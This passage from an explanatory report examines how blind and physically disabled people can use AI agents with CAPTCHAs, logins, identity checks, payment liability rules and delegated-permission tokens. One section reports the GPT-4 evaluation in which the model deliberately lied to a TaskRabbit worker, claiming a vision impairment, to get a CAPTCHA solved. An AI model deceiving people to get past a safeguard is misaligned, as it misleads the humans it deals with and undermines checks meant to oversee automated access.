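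The customer also has a strong case, because they have a real order and the money to pay for it, and the test has nothing to do with their honesty. W3C writes that CAPTCHAs without a usable alternative "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human". Blind people already ask relatives and paid interpreters to read inaccessible pages to them. An agent that did the same for one grocery order would do the shop no more harm than a relative would.

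A human helper deals with one customer at a time, and paid interpreters are far too expensive for a spammer, so human help does not undermine the test. An AI model that solves puzzles for anyone who asks would make it affordable for spammers to pass the test in bulk. The agent makers' ban is therefore defensible, but it protects everyone else by shutting out disabled users unless the site offers a test they can pass.

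An agent could make the handover to the user easier without solving the CAPTCHA itself. It could announce that a CAPTCHA has appeared, move the keyboard focus to it, and tell the user whether there is an audio or text version. It could also say how long the shop will hold the delivery slot, and keep a record of the basket in case the page times out.

### Exemptions and their abuse

hCaptcha offers two accommodations for people who can't do its visual puzzles. Visitors can choose the text question from a menu, but only if the website has switched it on. The other option, called accessibility authorisation, is available by default on every site that uses the service. The user registers with an email address, follows a login link and receives an encrypted cookie, a small file that the browser stores. When the user next meets hCaptcha, it either lets them through or gives them an accessible test,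 depending on the site's settings.

hCaptcha's accessibility cookie serves people who can't use an audio test, including deafblind people, and registered users may never have to do a puzzle. But the cookie works only several times a day, and users have to log in again to renew it and set it up on each device. Browsers that block tracking across websites may also block the cookie, so some users have to relax a privacy setting. AppleVis' *CAPTCHA*, a guide for blind users, recommends registering in advance because hCaptcha's menus and dialogs are "neither simple nor intuitive". Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that some users received endless error messages and still got the standard test.

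An agent running in a remote browser would not have the cookie stored on the customer's computer. An agent in the customer's own browser would, but hCaptcha's guidance describes only a person using the authorisation, so the customer can't tell whether an agent may use it for them.

hCaptcha's instructions mention no proof of disability. That makes registration quick and spares people from sending medical papers to a company they have never heard of, but it also makes a false claim easy. According to hCaptcha, abuse by bot operators "inevitably occurs" when a service offers accessibility options. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much of the inconvenience is necessary. The daily limit and repeated logins presumably help to contain abuse, but honest users have to put up with them as well.

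Requiring proof of disability for a CAPTCHA exemption would create a register of disabled people. W3C notes that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such registers strongly because of stigma and the loss of privacy. It distinguishes them from services that people join voluntarily as disabled users, such as Bookshare, a library for people with documented print disabilities. Bookshare members get books in return for disclosing their disability, whereas people who register for a CAPTCHA exemption would get only the access that other visitors already have.

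#### The model that claimed a vision impairment

A test of GPT-4 showed that a false claim of disability can persuade a person to solve a CAPTCHA for an AI model. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to examine whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an exercise in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA.

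The worker asked, apparently joking, whether they were talking to a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then provided the answer.

The excuse was believable because blind people do need this kind of help. If such lies became common, workers and websites would have more reason to doubt the next person who asked. An agent could truthfully tell a worker that it was acting for a blind customer, but the worker would have no way to check.

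### Proving something other than eyesight

New CAPTCHAs tend to bring new barriers. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a system that checks a thermal image of the visitor, who doesn't have to recognise anything but needs a suitable camera. Its developers compared it with reCAPTCHA among 50 volunteers, 20 of them visually impaired. They timed reCAPTCHA from when the test appeared, but their own system only from when the image was submitted. The comparison therefore leaves out the time spent taking the picture, which could be the hardest part for a blind person.

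#### Limits on how much a visitor can do

Much of the abuse that worries site operators depends on volume, which a site can restrict directly. W3C suggests that a ticket site might allow three searches a day, or that a site could slow its responses as a visitor makes more requests. A grocer could let an established customer or their agent place one order a day to the customer's usual address without a test, and keep the tests for new accounts.

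Rate limits have to allow for how agents and disabled people use a site. An agent that loses its place may load the same page many times, and a customer who corrects several mistakes may look like someone probing the site. Limits per account do little against an attacker who can open thousands of accounts.

Proof-of-work systems, which Friendly Captcha recommends, instead give the visitor's computer a calculation to do. If each request takes half a second of computing, one customer hardly notices, but a million requests take nearly six days on a single machine. The visitor doesn't have to see or hear anything, and a legitimate agent can pass as easily as a person. However, an attacker can rent more computers, and people with old computers wait longer. Some systems give harder calculations to visitors who look suspicious, so a switch user wrongly scored as suspicious could face a longer wait,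 though that would still be better than a puzzle they can't solve.

#### Anonymous tokens

A visitor who has passed one test could avoid many others by carrying evidence of it. Privacy Pass, a system that researchers published in 2018, does this without letting the issuer follow the visitor around the web:

1. The browser picks a secret random number and converts it into a value, T. It multiplies T by another random number, b, and sends the result to the issuer.
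2. The issuer multiplies this by its own secret key, k, and returns k × b × T.
3. The browser removes b and keeps k × T as a token.
4. To spend the token, the browser reveals the number behind T and proves that it holds k × T. The issuer checks this with its key and records the token as spent.

The issuer never saw T by itself in the first two steps, so it can't connect the token with the visitor who earned it. (The multiplication uses points on an elliptic curve, which prevents anyone from finding k by division.)

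The original system still began with a CAPTCHA, so it reduced the number of tests but didn't help someone who couldn't pass the first. hCaptcha wants to issue tokens to people who have registered for its accessibility authorisation, which would remove that obstacle and give them more privacy. Cloudflare proposed in 2021 that visitors could use a security key to show they are human instead. They could choose a key that suited their disability, and any fingerprint check would stay on the device.

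A token shows that someone passed a check earlier, but not that a person is present now. This is a weakness if the site's operator wants to exclude agents altogether. If the operator only wants to limit abuse, an issuer could give each person a modest number of tokens a day and let their agent use them. An online grocer, for example, would then have some protection against a thousand copies of an agent without knowing which customers are blind.

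#### Personhood credentials

A ticket seller that limits each person to four tickets needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same buyer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, check that each applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. The holder could prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each site would see a different pseudonym, so it could enforce its limit but couldn't link the holder's activity to their accounts on other sites. The paper also suggests that people could use the credentials to show that an AI agent is acting for a real person.

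With such a credential, a blind customer would enrol once instead of repeatedly facing tests of eyesight. But enrolment must be accessible. W3C notes that some people have no fingers to scan and that older people's fingerprints can become unreadable, so a system should accept several unrelated kinds of evidence. Being refused a credential could shut a person out of every website that required one, not just a single site, as failing a CAPTCHA does. Websites might also start requiring credentials where a simple limit would do, and people with good reasons to avoid the issuer would lose access.

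#### Letting declared agents in

A website can also let in some automated visitors instead of blocking them all. Google's Fraud Defense lets operators allow or block agents based on their risk score, type of automation and identity, which some agents can prove with a cryptographic signature. Shops have a commercial reason to let agents in. Zhen cites a projection that AI shopping assistants will raise the average order value by 25%, although Google has an interest in that claim because it sells Fraud Defense.

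With this arrangement, the agent can identify itself as an agent. The customer gets their groceries, and the shop can slow down or block an agent that misbehaves. But the shop has to choose to admit agents, and a list of approved ones would probably favour large companies over a student project such as Screen Agent. Shops that have neglected accessibility, for example by leaving the checkout button unlabelled, may also neglect to write a policy for agents.

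## Passwords, one-time codes and identity checks

A shop that allows agents still has to know whose account to open, so customers log in, usually with a password and often with a second step, such as a code sent to their phone. Banks and government services also check a new customer's identity, which can involve photographing a passport and looking into a camera. An agent can get through most logins without learning the customer's password, but the customer has to do the camera check in person.

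### Logging in, alone and with an agent

When a blind person types a password, the screen reader usually says "star" or "bullet" for each character. This stops people nearby from overhearing the password, but it hides typing mistakes from the user. A switch user who needs 15 seconds per character spends three minutes on a 12-character password. A password manager solves the problems of hidden mistakes and slow typing by storing passwords and filling them in.

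A password manager can also keep the password from an agent. The agent opens the login page, the user unlocks the manager, the manager fills the field, and the agent presses "Log in". The page displays the password as dots, so the agent's screenshots don't show it. The password can still leak, because an agent that reads the page's code may be able to read the field, and many login pages have an eye-shaped button that reveals the password. If the agent presses that button, its next screenshot may send the password to the AI company. The agent's maker can prevent this by pausing screenshots and page reading until the login is over. ChatGPT Work has a secure password form, but users who type slowly will have to type the password there themselves unless a password manager works in it.

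One-time codes add a time limit. With an authenticator app, the app and the website share a secret number. Each combines it with the current time to calculate the same six digits, which usually change every 30 seconds. A switch user who takes 15 seconds per digit needs 90 seconds to type a code, which has expired by then. An agent can enter all six digits at once if the user passes them on in time. That code works for only one login, but an agent that has the secret number can generate every future code. An agent that can read the user's text messages or email can fetch codes sent there, but it can also read the rest of the inbox and reset passwords on other websites.

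A passkey replaces the password with two linked keys. The user's device keeps the private key, and the website has the public one. To log someone in, the website sends a random number. The device asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, signs the number for that website, and returns the signature, which the website checks with the public key. The signature can't be used for any other login. An agent can start the login and wait while the user confirms on the device. It shouldn't know the PIN, because an agent that controls the whole computer could then confirm by itself. Passkeys are harder to use with an agent whose browser runs on a remote computer. The usual way to log in on another computer is to scan a QR code with the phone that holds the passkey, and the phone normally has to be near that computer.

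An agent can answer a security question, such as the name of a first pet, only if it has the answer. That answer may also open the user's accounts elsewhere. Users can't change the true answer, but they can invent a false one and store it in the password manager.

If the user is already logged in, an agent working in the same browser can skip the login altogether.

| Login step | How the agent can get through without the secret | How the secret can get out |
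|---|---|---|
| Password | Password manager fills the field | User types it in the chat, or the agent reveals the field |
| One-time code | User supplies a single code | User shares the number that generates the codes |
| Passkey | User confirms on the device | User tells the agent the device's PIN |
| Security question | Password manager fills in a stored answer | User tells the agent the answer |
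| Open session | No login needed | Agent copies the cookie that keeps the user logged in |

Keeping the password secret from an agent does not limit what the agent can do once it is logged in. In a grocery account, for example, it may be able to change the delivery address or spend a gift card balance.

### What WCAG requires of a login

WCAG 2.2 introduced a rule called Accessible Authentication, numbered 3.3.8. It says that no step of a login may depend on a "cognitive function test", such as remembering a password, copying out a code or solving a puzzle, unless that step meets one of four conditions:

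- The website offers another way to log in that involves no such test.
- Something is available to help with the test, such as a password manager or the ability to paste.
- The test is to recognise objects, such as cars in photographs.
- The test is to pick out a picture or other non-text content that the user gave the website earlier.

The stricter version, 3.3.9, does not allow the last two. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that the rule covers every step of a login, including second factors and account recovery, but not account creation. An ordinary password field can comply if a password manager can fill it in. A security question that needs a typed answer, such as the name of a first pet, requires recall, so it fails unless similar help or another way to log in is available.

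W3C gives several examples of logins that fail. One page blocks pasting and tells the user to type the password by hand. Another has six separate boxes for a six-digit code, so pasting the code fills only the first box.

Some login pages ask for particular characters of a password, such as the first, third and fifth. A password manager that stores only the whole password can't fill these in, so a blind user has to count through the password by ear. If the user wants an agent to do it, the agent needs the whole password. Asking for only a few characters is meant to protect the password from anyone spying on the login, but here it encourages the user to share the whole password with an agent.

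W3C wrote the rule mainly for people with cognitive disabilities, and a login that complies can still shut out other disabled people. The exception for recognising objects lets websites use picture CAPTCHAs that blind people can't solve. A website can also comply by requiring users to press a button on a USB key, which someone with limited hand movement may be unable to reach. W3C gives the good example of a website that lets users choose from several second factors.

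Codes that arrive on a second device are another gap. When a website texts a code to the user's phone, W3C assumes the user can get it onto the laptop's clipboard, and tests only whether the page allows pasting. It suggests, for example, emailing the code from the phone to the laptop, which could easily use up the time limit for someone who takes 15 seconds per action.

### Proving identity in front of a camera

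A login shows that the same customer has come back, while identity proofing first establishes who they are, for example when they open a bank account or apply for benefits. Online, the applicant usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A liveness check then looks for signs that the camera is filming a real person rather than a photograph, a mask or a generated video. The applicant may have to blink, smile or turn their head.

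Each step of an identity check can fail for a different reason. A blind applicant has to hold the correct side of the card inside a frame on the screen, and can't correct its position if the app's only guidance is a coloured outline. A tremor can blur the picture. Someone whose phone is mounted on a wheelchair may be unable to move it to the required angle. Face matching may reject a person whose face has been changed by burns, surgery or paralysis since the document photograph was taken.

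*Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, which India's Supreme Court decided in April 2025, began with an acid attack survivor who could not open a bank account because the identity check required her to blink. The court ordered the authorities to provide for other ways of proving that an applicant is a live person. The case does not show how often such checks reject disabled applicants.

ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US government agencies, argued in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, that a selfie with liveness detection is the critical step against large-scale fraud. It mentioned possible savings of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. ID.me sells these checks, which is a reason for caution about its estimate. But having to produce a matching live face for each identity would make fraud much harder for a criminal with a list of stolen names and document numbers. The company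 also acknowledged that some people need help completing the checks, and suggested using some of the savings to pay for better customer service.

An agent must not do the liveness check for its user. To pass, it would have to show the camera a stored photograph or a generated video, which the check is designed to catch. The user's consent wouldn't help, because the bank can't tell a video made with consent from one made by a thief. If banks accepted such videos, a thief with an agent could open accounts in disabled people's names. The bank might also mark an honest applicant's application as fraud if their agent tried this.

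The agent can still tell the applicant in advance which documents they will need, fill in their name and address, and read out error messages. At the camera step it has to hand over to the applicant. It could give spoken directions, such as "move the card to the left", if it could see the camera picture and the applicant was willing to share it with an AI company.

Some people can't meet the usual requirements for identity proofing and need a different kind of check. The previous edition of NIST's identity guidelines, since replaced by *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allowed "trusted referees" to help these applicants. NIST's *A.9 Use of Trusted Referees* states that this was optional, so an applicant could still find that a service had none. In its comments to NIST, ID.me discusses both trusted referees and "remote attended" proofing, in which a member of staff deals with the applicant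 from a distance, typically by video. ID.me wanted the provider to control the devices and premises used for this, because the staff handle personal data.

A person on a video call can tell a blind applicant how to hold the card, or accept a raised hand in place of a blink if the rules allow it. An in-person appointment removes the need to aim a phone, but it may require a journey the applicant can't easily make. Neither option is much use if applicants learn of it only after failing the automated check several times. An agent could look for these options at the start and book an appointment.

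### Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank login and asks it to pay a $60 electricity bill, but the agent sends $400 to the wrong account. If the recipient won't return the money, the customer, the bank or the agent's maker has to bear the loss. Which of them does depends on the country and how the agent paid.

#### The United States

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it "without actual authority" and the customer got no benefit (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a customer who reports the transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit is $500 for a later report within 60 days, and after that there is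 no limit. The 60 days run from the bank statement, so someone whose statements don't work with a screen reader can miss the deadline without knowing that anything is wrong.

These limits may not apply if the customer gave someone a card, code or other means of access and that person did more than the customer allowed. The customer then bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives a family member as an example. Blind people who let a relative log in to an inaccessible banking site already take this risk. If the same rule covers agents, the customer in the earlier example loses $400 instead of $50.

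For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the customer's loss to $50 unless the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. The big card networks promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

However, Visa's rules now cover AI agents. The 24 October edition makes cardholders responsible for anything done by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company whose agent pays with a Visa card, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). The provider must check the cardholder's identity and consent before storing card details, follow only the cardholder's criteria, and keep a confirmation of each order available for at least 120 days. The rules add no special way to dispute an agent's purchase. Chargeflow sells software that helps shops fight disputed charges,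 so it has reason to emphasise the rule that cardholders are responsible.

Newer payment services hide the user's card number from the agent. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for some US subscribers, the agent pays with a substitute number, and the user approves each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. People who can't use face recognition would need another way to approve payments, such as a fingerprint or passcode.

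A US bank can forbid customers to share passwords, but its contract can't make them liable for more than Regulation E allows. The exception for people who gave someone else the means of access is part of the official rules, so a bank can rely on it without a contract term.

#### The European Union and Britain

Under EU law, customers get their money back sooner. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerned a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details there, and the thief transferred about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

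The court ruled in October that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money afterwards, but it must prove gross negligence. A customer with little money can therefore still pay the rent during the dispute.

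The UK's 2017 payment rules treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed in the bank's terms, as Chargeflow explains. Another person can start a payment on the payer's behalf. Payment companies usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

| | A thief makes the payment | Someone with the customer's login exceeds their instructions |
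|---|---|---|
| US debit card or transfer | Customer loses up to $50 if they report it within two days | Customer can lose everything until they tell the bank to stop |
| US credit card | Customer loses up to $50 | The $50 limit may not apply |
| EU | Bank refunds, then may try to prove gross negligence | Depends on whether the customer authorised the payment |
| UK | Payment company usually bears the loss | Depends on whether the payment was within the customer's consent |

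In the EU and Britain, sharing a login may count as negligence, but it doesn't automatically make the customer responsible for every later payment, as it can in the US. A disabled customer using an agent is therefore probably better protected in the EU and Britain, unless the bank can show that the customer consented to the agent's payments.

### Rules that are about to change

US open-banking rules were supposed to reduce the need to share bank passwords. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed a rule that would let customers have their bank send their data to companies they authorise. This data includes the information needed to start payments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). A year later, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it, according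 to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025).

The CFPB's Section 1033 rule has not been repealed, but nobody can enforce it. The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review on 6 August 2026, and it was still there in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026). The issues under reconsideration include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access, and both could affect agents. Fees might make small accessibility projects too expensive to run. In Britain, banks already have to let regulated companies start payments with the customer's consent.

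The EU is close to replacing its payment rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Its provisions will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), so not before mid-2028.

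Under the new regulation, banks will have to refund customers who are tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank, subject to conditions. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* adds that a bank that fails to monitor transactions for fraud may have to pay refunds. Stricter monitoring could catch the stray $400, but it could also block legitimate payments by an agent that doesn't behave like its user.

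The European Commission proposed separate rules for shopping agents in November. Under its Digital Fairness Act, consumers could choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none, and they would keep their consumer rights whichever they chose. The proposal doesn't cover financial services, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it.

### What no regulator has settled

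Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents when it checked in November 2026, and US lawyers disagree about how existing rules apply to them. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says it is largely settled that customers who give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", bear the consequences unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether this rule applies when a customer gives an AI agent access.

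The commentary refers to giving access to a "person", and an agent is not obviously one. That may not help the customer much, because a bank could then argue that the customer made the payment with a tool, as with an automatic bill payment. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could instead end up insuring agents' mistakes without intending to. Regulation E also requires banks to deal with "incorrect" transfers, but this probably doesn't cover a transfer the bank carried out exactly as the agent instructed.

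It is also unclear whether it matters how the agent got access to the account, and no regulator has said that it does. A customer who types a password into a chat has disclosed it, while one who lets a password manager fill it in, or leaves a session open, lets the agent use the account without revealing the password. Treating the second customer as more careful would be reasonable and would encourage safer habits.

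In Europe, a bank might argue that a customer who gives an agent a password is grossly negligent. A blind customer could reply that they had no other way to pay a bill because the bank's login page was inaccessible. Regulators haven't said whether that argument would succeed, or whether the EU's new refund for victims of bank impersonation would apply if a fake bank message deceived the agent and the customer never saw it.

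The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents. It asks separately about financial inclusion but doesn't connect the two. The Treasury had not published a response by mid-November. In the US, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to ensure that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was too early for new laws on agents.

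In the meantime, customers can limit their losses by giving an agent access only to a separate account with a small balance and no overdraft. If the account holds $100, the agent can't send $400 to a stranger. A US customer who stops using an agent should change the password and tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to make payments, because the bank's liability for later payments may depend on that notice.

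## Giving an agent limited authority and proving it to a website

A password gives anyone who has it access to the whole account. It doesn't record who may use it, for which tasks or until when, so a website can't tell whether an agent is exceeding its instructions. The arrangements that let one person act for another are more precise, and several groups are trying to build an equivalent for software.

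### How people act for one another

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. It can cover a single act, such as selling a car, or all of a person's finances. Benefit agencies, insurers and banks have their own narrower arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who acts | For what | How long | How the person ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | An adult the person chooses | Whatever the document covers | Until the date or task it gives, or the person's death | Revokes it and tells everyone who relies on it |
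| Representative at the US Social Security Administration | Someone the person names to the agency | A benefit claim or appeal | Usually until the claim is settled | Tells the agency in writing |
| Representative for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people | Someone the person names on a form | Claims, appeals and complaints | One year for starting new appeals | Withdraws the appointment in writing |
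| Third-party mandate at a British bank | Someone the customer names to the bank | Running the account, within the bank's limits | Until the customer cancels it or loses mental capacity | Tells the bank |

In each case, the institution knows a second person is involved. If there is a dispute, it can compare what the representative did with what the document allowed.

Some of these arrangements exist for people who can't make a decision themselves, and they can take away more control than a disabled person needs to give up. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. That support must respect the person's will and preferences, avoid conflicts of interest and fit their circumstances. The UN committee that monitors the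 treaty concluded in 2014 that governments must replace guardianship with supported decision-making. Australia and Canada formally kept the option of letting someone else decide in some cases, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

In supported decision-making, the disabled person makes the decision with help. A 2015 Texas law, for example, lets an adult appoint a supporter who may gather information, explain the options and communicate the decision, but may not make it.

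Most blind people and people with limited hand movement don't need help deciding what to do. A blind resident renewing a parking permit, for example, knows what she wants and needs someone to submit the renewal through the city's website. American courts call a helper who signs another person's name at that person's direction an amanuensis, and they generally treat the signature as if the person had signed it themselves.

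An agent fills gaps in its instructions, as TaxyAI did when it picked one of three equally cheap drinks. Its permission therefore has to cover which choices it may make as well as which buttons it may press. The rule about conflicts of interest is relevant too, since an agent's maker might earn a commission from one of the shops.

A power of attorney can't name an AI agent, because software is not a legal person. But the law recognises "apparent authority", under which a person can be bound by a representative's acts if an outsider reasonably believed the person had authorised them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider it uncertain how courts will apply such ideas to AI. They propose giving each website a permission it can check, so that nobody has to rely on appearances.

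### From a signed form to a signed token

Many people have already given software limited permissions. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read their airline bookings by logging in to the airline's website and agreeing. The website then gives the service a token, a piece of data that lets it read the bookings. The service never receives the traveller's password, and the traveller can cancel the token later. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, and an extension called OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is.

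OAuth fits agents imperfectly. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that OAuth assumes the user is present to consent and passes permission only once, to one program. But an agent may work overnight or give part of the job to another agent. If developers use OAuth unchanged, the agent either reuses the user's own token or holds a broad, long-lasting key.

South and colleagues would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect in five steps:

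1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token identifying the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and a second token identifies the agent. The agent's maker could do this automatically when the user sets it up.
3. The user signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
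4. The agent presents the tokens to the website.
5. The website checks the signatures, the limits and whether the user has cancelled the permission.

The signature works like a passkey's. If an agent changed a $25 limit to $250, it would no longer match.

### Renewing a disabled parking permit

Suppose a resident's permit runs out on 31 December. Renewal costs $20 and requires a doctor's certificate, which she has saved on her computer. Her delegation token might contain the following fields. The values are invented, and a city could define the fields differently.

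| Field | Value | Effect on the portal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Resident 48213 | Opens only her record |
| Agent | Her agent's identifier and public key | Rejects the token if another program presents it |
| Service | The city's permit portal | Accepts the token here, while other websites refuse it |
| Actions | Read the permit, fill in the renewal, attach a file, pay, submit | Refuses anything else, such as a change of address |
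| File | A code calculated from the certificate's contents | Refuses any other document |
| Spending limit | $25 in total | Accepts the $20 fee but not a $60 one |
| Number of uses | One renewal | Refuses a second application |
| Passing it on | Not allowed | Refuses any agent that hers brings in |
| Validity | 6 p.m. on 7 December to 6 p.m. on 8 December | Refuses it before and after |
| Cancellation | An address to check | Refuses it once she has cancelled |
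| Signature | Made with her private key | Refuses the token if anything in it has changed |

The portal carries out an action only if every check succeeds. If the agent misreads the page and tries to replace her car's registration number, the portal rejects the change, even though she is logged in and the agent is genuine. If the agent had logged in with her password instead, the change would have gone through.

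The token can't prevent mistakes in actions it allows. For example, the agent could enter an old phone number on the renewal form, so the resident may still want to approve the form before the agent submits it.

The expiry time has to suit the user. A 30-minute token is safer if someone steals it, but a switch user might need longer to answer the agent's questions and would have to start again when the token expired. Allowing a full day but only one renewal is a reasonable compromise. Cancelling may not stop the agent immediately. If the portal checks for cancellations every 15 minutes, the agent could continue for up to 15 minutes after the resident cancels.

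#### Setting the limits

Few people would want to fill in eleven fields. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in ordinary words, such as "Renew my parking permit, change nothing else and spend no more than $25." A language model turns this into precise rules, which the user reviews before signing. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an agent that misunderstands its instructions can't break them.

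The review is the weak point because users may miss errors in the translation, as South and colleagues warn. Someone listening to eleven fields one after another could easily miss an error. A city could help by publishing a standard permission for renewing a permit. The resident would then need to check only the amount, the file and the date.

The resident also has to be able to give the permission with her own assistive technology. *AI Identity* describes a standard called CIBA that lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one where it started. An agent in a remote browser could use CIBA to send the request to her phone, where her screen reader works.

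South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to log in separately to authorise an agent at each service. If that takes a switch user twelve actions of 15 seconds each, authorising an agent takes three minutes for one website and half an hour for ten. They mention another extension of OAuth, User-Managed Access, that would let someone with several agents set rules for all of them in one place.

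### The main proposals in late 2026

#### Naming both the user and the agent

The OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. It criticises agents that browse as if they were the user, because the website can't tell whether the user or the agent is acting. It recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which contain separate entries for the user and the agent. The city's records would then show that an agent had renewed the permit on behalf of resident 48213.

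*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, adds rules for agents that delegate work to other agents. An agent could not grant more permission than it had, and the website would have to check every delegation in the chain. For instance, if the resident had allowed a separate payment agent, that agent could receive permission to pay $20 but not to read her medical certificate.

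The remaining difficulty is adoption. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a chain of permissions websites can verify.

#### Signing the agent's requests

Web Bot Auth solves the smaller problem of letting a website recognise the same agent each time it visits. It is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's maker publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

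According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the working group's draft of 1 September, a valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the key. The signature doesn't show that the agent is harmless, that a particular person sent the request or that anyone authorised it. The draft leaves user logins and delegation to other standards, and it provides no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The maker can remove the key from its list, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the list.

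A signature would let the parking permit portal recognise the resident's agent, but she would still need another way to show that the agent is allowed to renew her permit.

#### Recording what the user agreed to buy

Payment companies have concentrated on purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the customer is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket and the customer signs to accept them. If the customer will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

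Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card credential, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests to help shops recognise approved agents. These systems work better for buying the weekly groceries than for getting the parking permit. A payment mandate could authorise the $20 permit fee, but it wouldn't control whether the agent could read the resident's medical certificate or change her address.

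#### NIST and W3C

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened its work on agents in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper consists partly of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and revoke its keys. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the centre was still collecting comments in November.

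The project is mainly about organisations that run their own agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, describes a planned demonstration in "enterprise settings". A city can't register every resident's agent the way a company can register those its employees use. NIST's *Back to the Future* says consumer agents are harder because a website may not be able to tell them from people, especially when users share passwords. It says the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early phases of work on giving agents credentials tied to a user. It also says people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easy. For disabled users, how easy it is depends on whether they can complete the set-up without help.

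*Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026), proposed at W3C in March, would have websites publish rules that agents can read. A shop's rules might let an agent fill a basket but require a person to confirm the order. The agent could then tell a blind customer at the start that she will have to do the last step herself. Anyone can propose a community group, and W3C doesn't necessarily endorse its work.

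W3C also has a Web & AI Interest Group that considers accessibility and privacy, but the *Web & AI Interest Group Charter* (2025) limits it to reports. A proposed Agentic Web Working Group may matter more, because working groups can write standards. Flanagan noted in November that its draft charter lists two of W3C's accessibility groups as partners. That would give accessibility specialists a chance to comment before the design is fixed.

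| Proposal | What a website could check | Can it contain the user's limits? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | User, agent and permission | Yes | Research design |
| On-behalf-of tokens | User and agent | Yes, if the website supports them | No common format for chains of agents |
| Web Bot Auth | Which published key signed the request | No | Working-group draft |
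| Payment mandates | What the user agreed to buy | Yes, for purchases | Google's protocol published, card networks' systems launched |
| NIST's project | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Collecting comments |
| Agent-to-Web Framework | Nothing; agents read the website's rules | No | Early discussion |

### Websites that adopt none of this

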